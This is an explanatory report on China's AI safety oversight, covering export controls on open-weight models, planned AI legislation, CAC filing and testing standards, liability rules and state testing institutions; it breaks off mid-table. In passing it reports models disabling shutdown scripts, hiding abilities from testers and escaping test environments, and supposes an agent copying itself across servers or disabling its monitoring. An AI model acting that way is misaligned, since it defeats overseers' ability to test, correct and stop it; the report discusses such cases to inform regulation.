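The export controls have important exceptions. According to the commerce ministry's answers to reporters, reproduced by IT之家, the controls exclude technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. New open-source releases would receive licences automatically, in practice almost as soon as the company applied. The ministry also promised easier terms for exports that members of the World AI Cooperation Organization need for joint work. A company that lets foreigners use a restricted model over the internet, without giving them the weights, would not count as exporting it.

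That last exception makes some sense, because the company can watch for abuse and cut off a customer. The treatment of open-source releases fits the ministry's argument less well. A company that wanted to give a powerful model to one hospital in Jakarta could have its licence application examined, while a company that published the same model for everybody would get its licence automatically. The ban on malicious-code technology might cover a general model that was good enough at hacking, but Akin considers the scope of the controls unsettled.

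ChinaTalk points out that the controls also unintentionally give companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final, since technology that is already public would not be covered.

### Less cyber ability, or fewer weights

Around the time of the proposal, Tencent cut cyber functions from its Hy4 model and Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest Qwen. Moonshot removed dangerous cybersecurity material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the model's weights on 5 November.

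According to Moonshot figures reported by Colville, filtering lowered the model's cyber ability by an estimated 9.5 percentage points. The model still scored 81 on the company's internal cybersecurity test, compared with 33 for its predecessor. If the estimate and the test use the same scale, the unfiltered model would have scored about 90, so filtering offset only a small part of the improvement.

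Moonshot's team traced the jump to better coding data in general. A model that can repair software can also find its weaknesses. Colville concludes that filtering slows the growth of hacking ability but can't stop it while coding keeps improving. O'Brien's experiment suggests that deleting data may work better for biology, since a model can excel at office work without any knowledge of how to culture a virus.

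Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator, gave K3.1 Pro the highest cybersecurity score of any open-weight model. It also observed that K3.1 Pro, unlike Alibaba's Qwen, refused none of the evaluator's questions on safety grounds. Refusals are a weak safeguard in open-weight models because users can remove them.

In August, two months before the ministries published their proposal, Z.AI released the weights of GLM-5.3 only after reviewing the model and warning organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems.

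### The case for open weights

Moonshot knew that K3.1 Pro could help attackers. It said it published the model because defenders need strong models too, and it did not want that ability concentrated "in a few proprietary systems". Anthropic has kept its Mythos Preview out of general release and offers it to selected organisations for defensive work. A provincial hospital in Indonesia, for example, is unlikely to be selected, but it can use K3.1 Pro to search its software for vulnerabilities on its own computers, without sending patients' records to a foreign company.

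Moonshot also argued that its release had not extended what AI can do in cybersecurity, since Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored three points higher on an important test. This comparison supports its case less than it seems to, because Anthropic can refuse customers or close their accounts, while Moonshot has no such control over people who have downloaded its model.

At the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in early November, which the Cyberspace Administration of China helps to host, Premier Li Qiang praised open source as a way for countries to share the benefits of AI. Ministers from 20 countries agreed to cooperate more closely on open source. A DeepSeek researcher was more cautious, acknowledging that open release could amplify safety problems and that his lab was considering limits on some model abilities, but he insisted that closed models also carry risks. DeepSeek and Moonshot have a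 commercial stake in this debate, because free models have won Chinese companies users and trust around the world.

The argument that AI also helps defenders is strong for software. When a model finds a security flaw, the owner can fix it, and everyone who installs the fix is safer. The benefit still depends on who acts first. A bank with a large security team may repair its systems within a day, while a small waterworks may take a year, and an attacker with the same model needs only one slow target. The argument is much weaker for pathogens. Defenders cannot protect eight billion people as quickly as they can update software, because vaccines take months to develop and distribute even when they work.

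China could therefore defend open weights for models that write and repair code, and still withhold the weights of a model that gave an untrained person real help with a virus. This would require someone to test each model for that ability before its release and have the power to stop publication. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, says removing attack material from training data strikes a good balance of cost and effect, but he knows of no method that eliminates the risk. The October proposal would have the commerce ministry process a form before each large release, but approval would be automatic under the terms announced so far.

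## The call for a national AI safety oversight system

To keep a dangerous model off the market, somebody has to test it first and have the legal power to stop its release. The Communist Party promised a system for overseeing AI safety in July 2024. Officials have since described many of its parts, but by early December 2026 they had not published a draft of a general AI law or said which body would run the system.

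### The clause of July 2024

The Central Committee met from 15 to 18 July 2024 and adopted a resolution with some 300 reforms, which it wants to complete by 2029. One of them is 建立人工智能安全监管制度, literally "establish an AI safety oversight system". Bit Wise's ChinaTalk article *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum* quotes the English version, in which China will "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The translators used the plural, but the Chinese noun can be singular or plural, so the Party may have meant one system or a collection of rules.

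The same sentence begins with a promise to strengthen cybersecurity, so the translators rendered *anquan* as "security" in the first half and "safety" in the second.

The clause is in the resolution's chapter on national security, among measures for public safety. It follows passages on disaster relief, industrial accidents, food and medicine, and biological risks. This suggests the drafters saw AI as a hazard for the state to inspect, much as it inspects medicines. They put a separate promise to improve the management of generative AI in a part about the internet and public opinion, so on paper at least, the Party treated AI safety and the politics of what chatbots say as separate tasks.

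Matt Sheehan called the clause "the clearest indication we've seen" that worries about AI safety had reached the top leadership. Still, the clause is only a few words in a 50-page document that mentions AI four times.

Party publishers issued guides to help officials study the resolution, and part of one appears in CSIS's *100 Questions for Study and Guidance*. In August 2024, The Economist described a guide for officials that Xi had reportedly edited. According to the guide, officials should give up unrestrained growth that sacrificed safety, AI had to stay controllable because it would affect the fate of all humanity, and regulators should act before harm occurred.

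That last point requires more than the clause does. To act before an accident, a regulator has to examine a model before its launch, and perhaps during training, whereas one that acts only afterwards can rely on complaints and court cases. Early examination needs staff who understand the technology and a legal right to enter the laboratory.

The first document to follow was version 1.0 of TC260's framework, in September 2024. China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media and politics, described it as a roadmap, or even a wish list, for the industry.

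### The Five-Year Plan and the reports of March 2026

Five-year plans shape what Chinese ministries spend money on and what officials try to achieve. The 15th, which covers 2026 to 2030, mentions AI 30 times, according to AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). The 14th plan mentioned AI safety technology only briefly.

In the new plan, the government promises to strengthen its existing algorithm registration and security assessments. It also promises to manage risks throughout an AI system's life, with safety monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Xi had asked the Politburo for nearly the same things in April 2025.

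The planners named only three specific dangers: data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. AI Safety in China considers the general wording sensible for a document that has to last five years. But an official following the plan would have a reason to pay for deepfake detectors and no explicit reason to pay for tests of whether a model can help make a virus. The planners also called for "exploring pathways" to 通用人工智能, which can mean either artificial general intelligence or, less ambitiously, general-purpose AI.

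In reports to the legislature that month, three parts of the state approached the promise differently. Premier Li Qiang called for faster adoption of AI agents and for better AI governance, a phrase that had not appeared in a government work report before. The NDRC wanted to speed up work on a framework for preventing and controlling AI safety risks. The legislature's Standing Committee promised only more research on AI legislation.

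Cao and Jiang (2026) report in *Emerging sectors in legislative focus* that the Standing Committee also planned a law against cross-border corruption. According to Xinhua, the committee passed that law on 6 November 2026, along with laws on Antarctic activities and public-interest litigation. It did not pass an AI law that day, which shows its caution.

Miao Wei, a former industry minister who sits on the Standing Committee of China's main political advisory body, made a more practical proposal. He wanted several departments to share an emergency system for AI and hold regular drills. The industry ministry deals with telecoms networks, the CAC with online services and the police with crimes, so an AI agent copying itself onto servers in three provinces could involve all three. A drill for that case would show whether the company's engineers knew whom to call, and whether the person who answered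 could order a data centre to disconnect the servers.

### Chen Yixin's six risks

On 13 September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, set out his view of AI in a magazine published by the CAC. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) calls the article one of the clearest accounts so far of how China assesses the technology's dangers. Chen listed six:

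- **Political security:** "hostile forces" use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict.
- **Cyberattacks:** models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber make it cheaper to find and exploit weaknesses in software.
- **Espionage and leaks:** foreign agencies use AI to gather data, while Chinese users give sensitive information to foreign AI services.
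- **Technological monopoly:** certain countries restrict access to advanced technology in the name of national security.
- **Social governance:** opaque algorithms and poisoned training data may worsen prejudice, and it is unclear who is responsible for automated decisions.
- **Warfare:** AI helps armies to identify targets and make decisions.

None of these headings concerns an AI system that escapes human control. The next day, TC260 released version 3.0 of its framework, which gives examples of models that had disabled shutdown scripts and hidden their abilities from testers. Chen could count some of those failures as cyberattacks, but his list mostly covers people and states that use AI against China.

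The Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reports that Chen put the Party's overall leadership first among his remedies, followed by closer coordination and better early warning. China Daily's English-language report, *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), starts with coordination between departments and leaves out the Party's leadership.

Chen proposed an AI security supervision platform to monitor risks and issue warnings. He also wanted regular guidance for companies and government departments, stronger security reviews, and specific laws on the research, development, use and oversight of AI. Neither newspaper names an agency to run the platform.

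The word "research" would extend the state's oversight beyond the 2023 measures on generative AI, which cover services for the public in China and exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public. Under those measures, a laboratory could train a model that was good at hacking into power stations and use it privately without being covered. A law that covered research could require a review while the model was still in the laboratory.

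### The NDRC's announcement of November 2026

The NDRC next described the system on 3 November, when Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of its department for innovation and high technology, promised faster work on "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation (基础性综合性立法), according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Other laws would cover data, computing power, algorithms and important uses. Safety standards and ethical rules would apply to AI systems throughout their life cycle.

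The commission's spokesman, Jiang Yi, had been more explicit on 31 July, when he promised to speed up the "AI Law" (人工智能法) itself, according to the Chinese wording carried by etnet, a Hong Kong news service. Tang (2026), in *AI-related industries maintain over 30% growth in H1*, reports that he also promised systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. "Foundational, comprehensive legislation" could mean the same law, or it could allow for several statutes.

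According to the South Korean broadcaster SBS, Wang also said developers and operators should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. The government would review the rules regularly, amend outdated ones, and set up regulatory sandboxes for different sectors.

Disclosure may be the most useful of these ideas, because a company usually learns about a failure long before anyone else. If a company finds that an agent has disabled its own monitoring software, a report could lead other companies to check for the same fault. But the rule would have to specify who receives what information. Publishing a vulnerability before it is repaired would help attackers, so the company should tell the regulator and affected customers first, and the public once a repair exists.

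According to Caiwen, a Chinese financial news outlet, Wang acknowledged that several AI safety incidents had occurred around the world in 2026 and called on countries to share vulnerability notices and coordinate their warnings. IT之家 reports that the NDRC also plans to monitor job losses, trace the misuse of AI, protect children and old people, and discourage emotional dependence on chatbots.

### Proposed, drafted or in force

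Later in November the National Data Administration, under the NDRC, published draft opinions on data for AI. According to etnet, the draft would require companies to set up emergency procedures and a channel for complaints. A company that had followed the law and taken reasonable precautions could cite this to reduce or escape liability if something went wrong. That would give companies a reason to comply even without the threat of a penalty.

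This table shows how far each part of the promised system had got by early December 2026.

| Part | Status | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| General AI law | Proposed | Official promises; drafts by scholars |
| Responsible body | Proposed | Scholars' drafts give the job to one body; in practice several agencies share it |
| Monitoring | Proposed nationally, partly in force | Chen's platform is an idea; the CAC already registers public AI services |
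| Early warning | Proposed | Promises in the Five-Year Plan and from Chen and the NDRC |
| Emergency response | Proposed nationally, drafted for companies | The National Data Administration's draft opinions |
| Incident disclosure | Proposed for AI, in force for cybersecurity | Network operators must already report serious cybersecurity incidents |
| Standards for the whole life of a system | Proposed in general, being drafted for agents | The planned mandatory standard on agent safety |

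The parts of the oversight system already in force come from rules on online services and cybersecurity. These rules work best when a company offers a product to the public or a hacker breaks into a network. A case in which an unreleased model deceives its testers may involve neither.

### Why there is still no general AI law

The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI law among the bills it was preparing. In 2025 the State Council dropped the bill and promised only to advance legislation for the "healthy development" of AI.

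Comprehensive AI legislation returned to the agenda in 2026, but without a date for a bill. In the preface to its plan of 11 May, the State Council promised to speed up such legislation, but none of the 14 draft laws it planned to send to the legislature that year was about AI, as National Law Review's *China’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) shows. In its own plan of the same day, the NPC Standing Committee asked the relevant bodies to research and draft AI legislation, with any debate to depend on circumstances. Vice justice minister Wu Zeng nevertheless called comprehensive AI legislation a priority that month, according to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026).

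Scholars have moved faster than the government. In March 2024 a group of them published a draft law, available in English as AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024). Article 9 would require developers and providers to assess the safety risks of their products and set up human supervision. Article 35 would let people seriously affected by an AI decision demand an explanation, reject a decision made by AI alone, and have it made again with a human taking part. For example, someone denied a loan by a bank's algorithm could ask for a loan officer to reconsider the application.

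The draft is also generous to industry, as it would let developers train models on copyrighted works without permission or payment under certain conditions. It would give a "main oversight department" for AI several powers, including the power to put another operator in charge of a computing centre that ran into serious danger. The scholars' draft has no official standing, and neither does a rival draft from Zhejiang University, which Caixin covered in October 2026.

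### One statute or many narrow rules

Chinese officials call their present method "small incisions" (小切口), with separate rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots that imitate people. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, defended it in a July 2026 interview with Legal Daily, arguing that industries differ so much that a general law would have to rely on vague principles. An article covering both lonely teenagers who use AI companions and blackouts in power grids, for example, might say only that AI should be safe. Zhi would delay a national law until court cases, local laws and experience with narrow rules had shown what it should contain.

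Much of this experiment is taking place in the provinces. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), published in the Xinhua-owned magazine Outlook, describes a wave of local AI bills, including ones in Jiangsu, Guangdong, Hangzhou and Nanjing. They build on laws that Shenzhen and Shanghai passed in 2022, which require advance assessment for high-risk uses but only prior disclosure and subsequent control for others. Jiangsu would require companies to give affected people an explanation of certain algorithmic decisions in health care, finance and the courts. Hangzhou wants to stop employers using AI as a pretext for abusive layoffs.

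All the new bills have "promotion" of the AI industry in their titles, and cities compete for AI companies. A city that imposed a costly safety test might lose a laboratory to a neighbour that did not. Local trials are therefore a poor way to learn how to restrain a powerful model, though they work well for questions such as whether patients understand an explanation of a diagnosis. Officials and scholars who spoke to Outlook also accepted that some questions need national law, above all who is liable when AI causes harm.

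Suppose a company in Shenzhen develops a diagnostic model, a software firm in Nanjing builds it into a product, and a hospital in Chengdu uses the product on a patient who then receives the wrong treatment. The developer may blame the software firm for changing the model, the firm may blame the hospital for ignoring a warning, and the hospital may blame both. Shenzhen's local rules cannot settle the dispute because they do not apply in Chengdu.

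A statute could also give regulators powers that ministries cannot give themselves. Under the Administrative Licensing Law, a ministry may not create a new licence through its own rules. A 2021 State Council notice generally limits fines under such rules to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan for violations that harm life and health or financial security. Either sum is tiny for a laboratory that has spent a billion yuan on training a model. If the government wanted to license the training of the most capable models, or to impose fines large enough to affect such a company, it would need a law or at least a State Council regulation.

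Zhi accepts part of this argument and wants to move algorithm registration and security assessment into higher-ranking law to give them more authority. He disagrees with supporters of a general law mainly about when to pass it. But one of his conditions for a general law is that legislators understand how AI develops, and the technology may keep changing faster than they can learn, so this condition might never be met.

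In the same Legal Daily interview, Dai Xin of Peking University proposed that the law concentrate on setting out who decides what and by which procedure. Such a law could be short, naming the responsible body, giving it the right to inspect and stop a model, and leaving the technical thresholds to standards that experts revise every year. This would answer most of Zhi's worry about vagueness, because the law would be precise about powers.

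A national oversight system would not solve the problem of enforcement. The CAC issued rules in November 2022 requiring labels on AI-made video, but nearly two years later China Media Project found that some large companies removed the watermark for customers who paid. Regulators may overlook missing safety tests in the same way.

China is unlikely to pass a general AI law soon. The Standing Committee usually debates a bill at three sessions before voting, and sessions are normally about two months apart. In March 2026, AI Safety in China predicted that lawmakers would keep adding AI provisions to existing laws. Officials have since made stronger promises, but nothing they have published contradicts that forecast.

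### Who should run the system

Chen's article makes the choice of a regulator harder because he combines two purposes. He wants to protect people from data theft, biased algorithms and attacks on infrastructure, and to protect the Party from rumours, "harmful information" and attempts to stir up hostility. The Party's 2024 resolution put AI safety and generative AI's effect on public opinion in different chapters. Chen wants one system to handle both, and he lists the political danger first.

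Some of that danger affects everyone. In Digi24's *Șeful spionilor chinezi avertizează că IA poate fi o amenințare directă*, a Romanian version of a New York Times report, Kyle Chan gives the example of a fake video of Xi making an announcement. If the announcement were about war or a bank closure, people could get hurt before anyone corrected it.

But "harmful information" can also be true. Suppose a hospital's AI system prescribes ten times the correct dose, and the patient's daughter posts about it online with an AI-made cartoon of the hospital's director. A safety regulator should treat her post as an incident report and check every hospital that uses the system, but a political security official might treat it as an attempt to stir up anger and delete it. If the same office did both jobs, it could delete a warning that its monitoring platform was meant to detect.

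Each of the existing candidates has a serious weakness. The Ministry of State Security knows a great deal about software vulnerabilities, but it also has an interest in exploiting them. Since September 2021, makers of network products have had to report vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within 48 hours. In a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the state security ministry gained access to these reports, which could help its hackers. Foreign laboratories would hesitate to send warnings to a system that gave the ministry such access, and this would weaken Wang's plan for sharing vulnerability notices between countries. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, reads Chen's article as a sign that Beijing approaches safety talks as an adversary and will not give up political security for an international agreement.

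The NDRC can coordinate ministries, but it also has to spread AI through the economy. At the briefing on 3 November, Wang promised oversight and also praised China's 56,000 smart factories. An official whose success depends on the number of smart factories has a reason to dislike safety tests that would close some of them.

The CAC is the most likely choice. It already decides which chatbots can be released to the public, and one of its senior officials warned in September about models that escape their test environments. But for years it has mainly judged AI by the content it produces. It would be better to keep the CAC's censors out of judging dangerous capabilities and to send incident reports to a separate technical body with its own engineers. Aviation offers a model, since pilots report more mistakes when crash investigators are not also the people who punish pilots.

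Such a body would still answer to the Party, which Chen puts at the head of the system. Although it could not protect the daughter if her post embarrassed a powerful official, it could give the hospital's engineers somewhere to report the overdose without going through the state security ministry.

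## How AI oversight in China works now

China has no general AI law, but before a company can put a chatbot online, it has to test the model, file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and wait for an answer. The filing requirement dates from 2023. Ministries, standard-setters and judges have since added rules on labels, accidents and lawsuits.

A hypothetical company in Hefei is training its own model and wants to offer it to the public as a household assistant that answers questions about tax forms, recipes and stains.

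### Who has to file

A company has almost nothing to report about an AI model as long as only its own staff use it, because the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) exempt AI that is not offered to the public.

The exemption ends when a service launches to the public. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". People will ask even a stain-removal assistant about politics, so a company that skipped the filing would be taking a large risk. The phrase is older than the chatbot rules. According to the law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), it also appears in the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in a news or video feed, and in the January 2023 rules on "deep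 synthesis", software that generates text, voices and images.

The company applies through the cyberspace office of its province, Anhui, and the national CAC completes the filing. The application includes the company's self-assessment report, test questions, list of blocked keywords and rules for labelling training data.

Companies that don't train a model face lighter requirements. If the Hefei company built its assistant on a model that Alibaba had already filed, it would only have to register the application with the local office. Either way, it must display the model's name and its filing or registration number prominently or on the product's details page.

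### What the company has to test

The 2023 measures do not specify what makes an assessment good. The numerical criteria are in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China that took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is only recommended, but it is intended to support filing and registration.

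The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial violations such as copying protected works, and seven are violations of people's rights, including their rights to health, reputation and privacy. The last two, inaccurate and useless answers, matter mainly for sensitive services such as medicine and finance.

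Testing starts with the training data. Before the company collects text from a website, it examines a random sample. If more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", meaning it contains any of the first 29 risks, the company cannot collect text from that website. It checks again after collecting the data, then filters everything that remains.

| Check | Minimum size | Passing result |
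|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions, checked once by people and once by software | 1,000 questions each time, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
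| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

Without the last test, a developer could avoid forbidden output by making a model refuse every question that mentions China. The questions that a general model should answer therefore have to cover China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", and the model has to discuss these subjects acceptably.

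The company must also keep a library of at least 10,000 blocked keywords and update it weekly. It must look for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and keep the computers that train the model separate from those that serve customers. It must reassess the model after every important update.

Because the main pass mark is an average, a model can pass while handling one risk badly. In a bank of 2,000 questions, as few as 20 need to concern harm to someone's physical or mental health, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten. If the Hefei model answered all ten dangerously and everything else well, it would score 99 per cent, nine points above the pass mark. A minimum score for each risk would fix this with little extra work, since the company already has to sort its questions by risk.

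Companies also write their own question banks. Some of the largest developers, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, helped draft the standard. CSET, the American research centre that translated it, says it is unclear whether the state can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese firms compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

### Filing as permission, and the delays of 2023

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing, and another 955 applications built on filed models had completed registration, according to the latest count from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The CAC gives no figure for companies it turned away.

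Filings and registrations are growing quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 filings and 435 registrations by the end of 2025, so registrations more than doubled in ten months. In September and October 2026, 133 services completed filing, about two a day. Officials have also tried to shorten the wait. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that companies in Beijing had filed 216 models by February 2026, that the city government gives applicants individual guidance, and that filing there takes two months on average.

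At that pace, the CAC can't spend long on each model. A thorough search for dangerous abilities can take a specialist team weeks, and most of these services are probably too weak to need such a search. But the filing system treats the stain assistant much the same as one of the country's most capable models.

The delayed chatbot launches of 2023 remain the best evidence that the state can withhold permission. Baidu presented Ernie Bot on 16 March but let in only invited users. The CAC published draft measures on generative AI in April, and the final version took effect on 15 August. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to everyone on 31 August, and several rivals, including SenseTime, Baichuan and Zhipu, launched their chatbots the same day.

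The first Chinese chatbots were clumsy and their makers were short of chips, which may account for some of the delay. But the need for permission explains much better than those problems why competitors opened on the same day, two weeks after the rules took effect.

The wait also gave companies time to influence the rules. The April draft required AI-generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed. The final measures only require developers to take effective steps to make it more accurate. The CAC delayed these products when most people thought of chatbots as a novelty, and it has not shown that it would delay a model that banks, factories and ministries were waiting to use.

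### After launch: the bleach incident

The Hefei assistant passes and goes online. Four months later, a user asks how to clean a very dirty bathroom, and the assistant's answer is to mix bleach with an acidic descaler. The mixture gives off chlorine gas, and she ends up in hospital.

Under Article 14 of the 2023 measures, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating it, remove it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities. The advice very likely counts as illegal content, because Article 4 forbids services to endanger people's physical well-being. Article 14 does not define "promptly" in hours. The company could block questions about bleach the same afternoon, retrain the model over the next few weeks, and then repeat its safety assessment, because the standard expects one after every important update.

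The national rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025, do set deadlines. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a serious incident, central government bodies have two, and most other companies have four. They must then submit a full report within 30 days after the incident ends. But these rules cover damage to networks, data and the applications that run on them. The assistant was working normally when it gave the advice, so the four-hour deadline probably does not apply.

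If a hacker had altered the model, the company would have a cybersecurity incident. But a single poisoning would probably not be serious enough to meet the thresholds, which include a leak of more than a million people's personal information or direct losses above five million yuan.

China's national emergency plan, revised in early 2025, mentions AI safety alongside more familiar dangers such as epidemics and cyberattacks. Officials can see from this that an AI failure could become an emergency, but the plan gives the Hefei company no deadline or contact for reporting one.

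The CAC can inspect the company and ask about its training data and algorithms, and the company has to cooperate. If the company fixes the fault, it may receive only a warning. If it refuses, or if the circumstances are serious, the CAC can suspend the service.

### The rules and their penalties

| Rule | In force since | What it adds | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures | August 2023 | Assessment and filing before launch; correction and reporting of illegal content | Warning, order to correct, suspension; fines only under other laws |
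| Labelling measures | September 2025 | Visible labels, and hidden marks in the file's data | Penalties under other laws; a product that breaks the accompanying mandatory standard may not be sold |
| Incident-reporting rules | November 2025 | Deadlines of one, two or four hours | Penalties under other laws, heavier for concealing or delaying a report |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | An article on AI, and higher fines | Up to 10 million yuan in the gravest cases; suspension or loss of licence |
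| Rules on human-like AI services | July 2026 | Duties for AI companions | Low limits on any fines of their own; otherwise penalties under other laws |
| Supreme People's Court opinions | September 2026 | Guidance to judges on who pays for harm | Compensation to the victim |

The labelling measures would matter to the Hefei company if its assistant also generated images or speech. They contain a large exception. A provider may supply content without a visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it, and the provider keeps a record for at least six months. This exception resembles the paid removal of watermarks that China Media Project found in 2024.

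China Daily's *Nation to update cyber law to strengthen AI oversight* (2025) reports that the legislature's spokesman promised the AI article in the amended Cybersecurity Law would support research. Companies are more likely to notice the fines. The highest fines apply to disasters such as the loss of a critical system's main functions, or to especially serious failures to stop prohibited content. Suspension threatens a large developer more than even the highest fine, because customers may not come back.

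The rules on human-like services cover AI that imitates a personality and forms emotional bonds with its users. The Hefei company would come under them if it gave its assistant the personality of a kindly grandmother who remembered the user's troubles and asked about them every evening. In the draft of December 2025, the CAC proposed that a human employee take over the conversation when a user threatened suicide. This form of human control would require staff, so a company with five million users could not comply just by adding a stop button.

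Enforcement is easiest to see in campaigns. In July 2026 the CAC announced that the first stage of a campaign against the misuse of AI had dealt with more than 14,000 offending products and removed over six million items of illegal information, according to the law firm Merits & Tree. The number of offending products is more than six times the number of services and applications that had filed or registered by October. The two figures may count different things, since a "product" might be a small feature or a single chatbot character, but they suggest that a good deal of Chinese AI reaches the public without being filed or registered.

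### Who pays for the damage

The woman in hospital may want compensation. Until recently, judges had little to guide them, although Chang Tsi & Partners' *China's First Judicial Rules On AI Disputes* (2026) counts more than sixty AI cases that had become public in China by August 2026.

In 24 articles of opinions issued on 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court instructed lower courts on how to apply existing law to AI disputes. The opinions create no new kind of liability. Unless a statute provides otherwise, a victim has to show that somebody was at fault. According to Hunton's *China’s Supreme Court Issues Guidance on Adjudicating AI-Related Disputes*, judges should consider how autonomous the system was, how open the company was about it, what precautions the company took, and whether the user could have foreseen the harm.

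Chang Tsi & Partners describe two earlier cases with different outcomes. One provider escaped liability because it clearly warned users of its model's limits. A search platform lost a defamation case because it put false, AI-generated text next to the claimant's photograph. The Hefei company would point to the warning under its chat window about possible errors. The woman could answer that a household assistant should give reliable answers about bleach, and that the warning didn't mention gas.

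Her case would be easier if a cleaning robot had mixed the chemicals, because the court limits product liability to AI in a physical form, such as robots and cars. The maker of a defective robot can be liable even if it was careful, but a chatbot provider is liable only if it was careless. This difference applies even if the same model gives the same advice and the injury is identical.

If the company refuses without good reason to hand over its records, the opinions also let the judge assume that the records support the woman's account. People whose faces or voices appear in AI fakes can ask for an order to stop the abuse before a full trial (Global Times, *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes*, 2026). Once someone notifies a provider that its system is defaming them or invading their privacy, the provider is liable for the damage if it does not act in time.

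Courts can order careless developers to pay damages, but only after harm has occurred. A lawsuit gives other developers a reason to test for dangerous advice, but it is a poor safeguard against a failure that would injure thousands of people at once.

### The laboratories and the safety network

The company does most of the testing itself. Several state-backed institutions also test models, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which is part of the industry ministry (MIIT). In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found that these institutions test for outputs ranging from answers that could harm China's national image to advice on making dangerous chemicals, but that the quality and nature of the tests are sometimes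 unclear.

MIIT wants a more uniform safety test, and on 13 July 2026 one of its research centres invited companies and experts to help build a benchmark because it thought existing frameworks inadequate. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the benchmark will examine content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It will combine automated attacks on the model with human checks and cover jailbreaks, invented facts and data leaks.

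The benchmark is to cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the national standard. The research centre also helped draft that standard, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. If the benchmark follows the standard's list of risks, companies will have a common set of tests instead of writing their own question banks, which would make results easier to compare. It would not by itself extend testing to whether models hack, copy themselves or hide their abilities.

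Those dangers are closer to the concerns of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. It is a coalition of state-backed research centres, institutes under MIIT, and universities such as Tsinghua. Its leading figures include the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council. The association uses a telephone number and address at Tsinghua.

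CnAISDA has no regulatory power, so it cannot demand access to a model, order a company to change one or delay a launch. Singer and colleagues found in June 2025 that it did not test models under its own name, although some members did. Its main work was to represent China abroad and advise the government. They argue that a network spares the government from having to choose one institution over the others. The drawback is that no single institution is responsible if all the members overlook a dangerous model.

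Singer and colleagues date the association's launch to February 2025, at an event alongside the AI summit in Paris. Its members had already been working on AI safety for years, and its legal relationship to the government is unclear, so other accounts could date it from an earlier agreement or a later ceremony. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, more modestly calls it a research network and mentions development before safety.

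### Do the reviews only check politics?

Critics say that Chinese reviewers mainly care whether a chatbot will embarrass the Party, and much in the national standard supports this view. Its list of risks begins with violations of "socialist core values", a group of eight risks headed by subversion. Each of the eight needs at least 200 blocked keywords, twice as many as each kind of discrimination, while the standard sets no minimum for privacy or health. Similarly, the questions a model should refuse only have to cover core values and discrimination.

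The list is broader than the criticism suggests. The main question bank must include at least 450 questions on discrimination and 400 on core values, and some of the core values questions concern terrorism, violence and pornography, which regulators elsewhere also worry about. The company also has to get consent for using personal data, respect copyright, train its data labellers and search for backdoors, and most of this would be familiar to a European regulator.

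The more serious problem is that nearly all the tests concern the content of a model's responses. The standard's list of 31 risks does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or resistance to shutdown, and the standard does not instruct testers to ask a model how to make a virus.

The work on dangerous chemicals that Singer and colleagues describe shows that Chinese laboratories know how to run more extensive tests. But they run these tests as research, and a bad result doesn't automatically stop a filing. It would be a large step forward if the CAC asked for such tests from developers of the most capable models, but not from the developer of the stain assistant.

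### Three cases

The system was built for products like the household assistant. The result depends heavily on who has access to the model.

| | Public assistant in China | Open weights published abroad | Model still inside the company |
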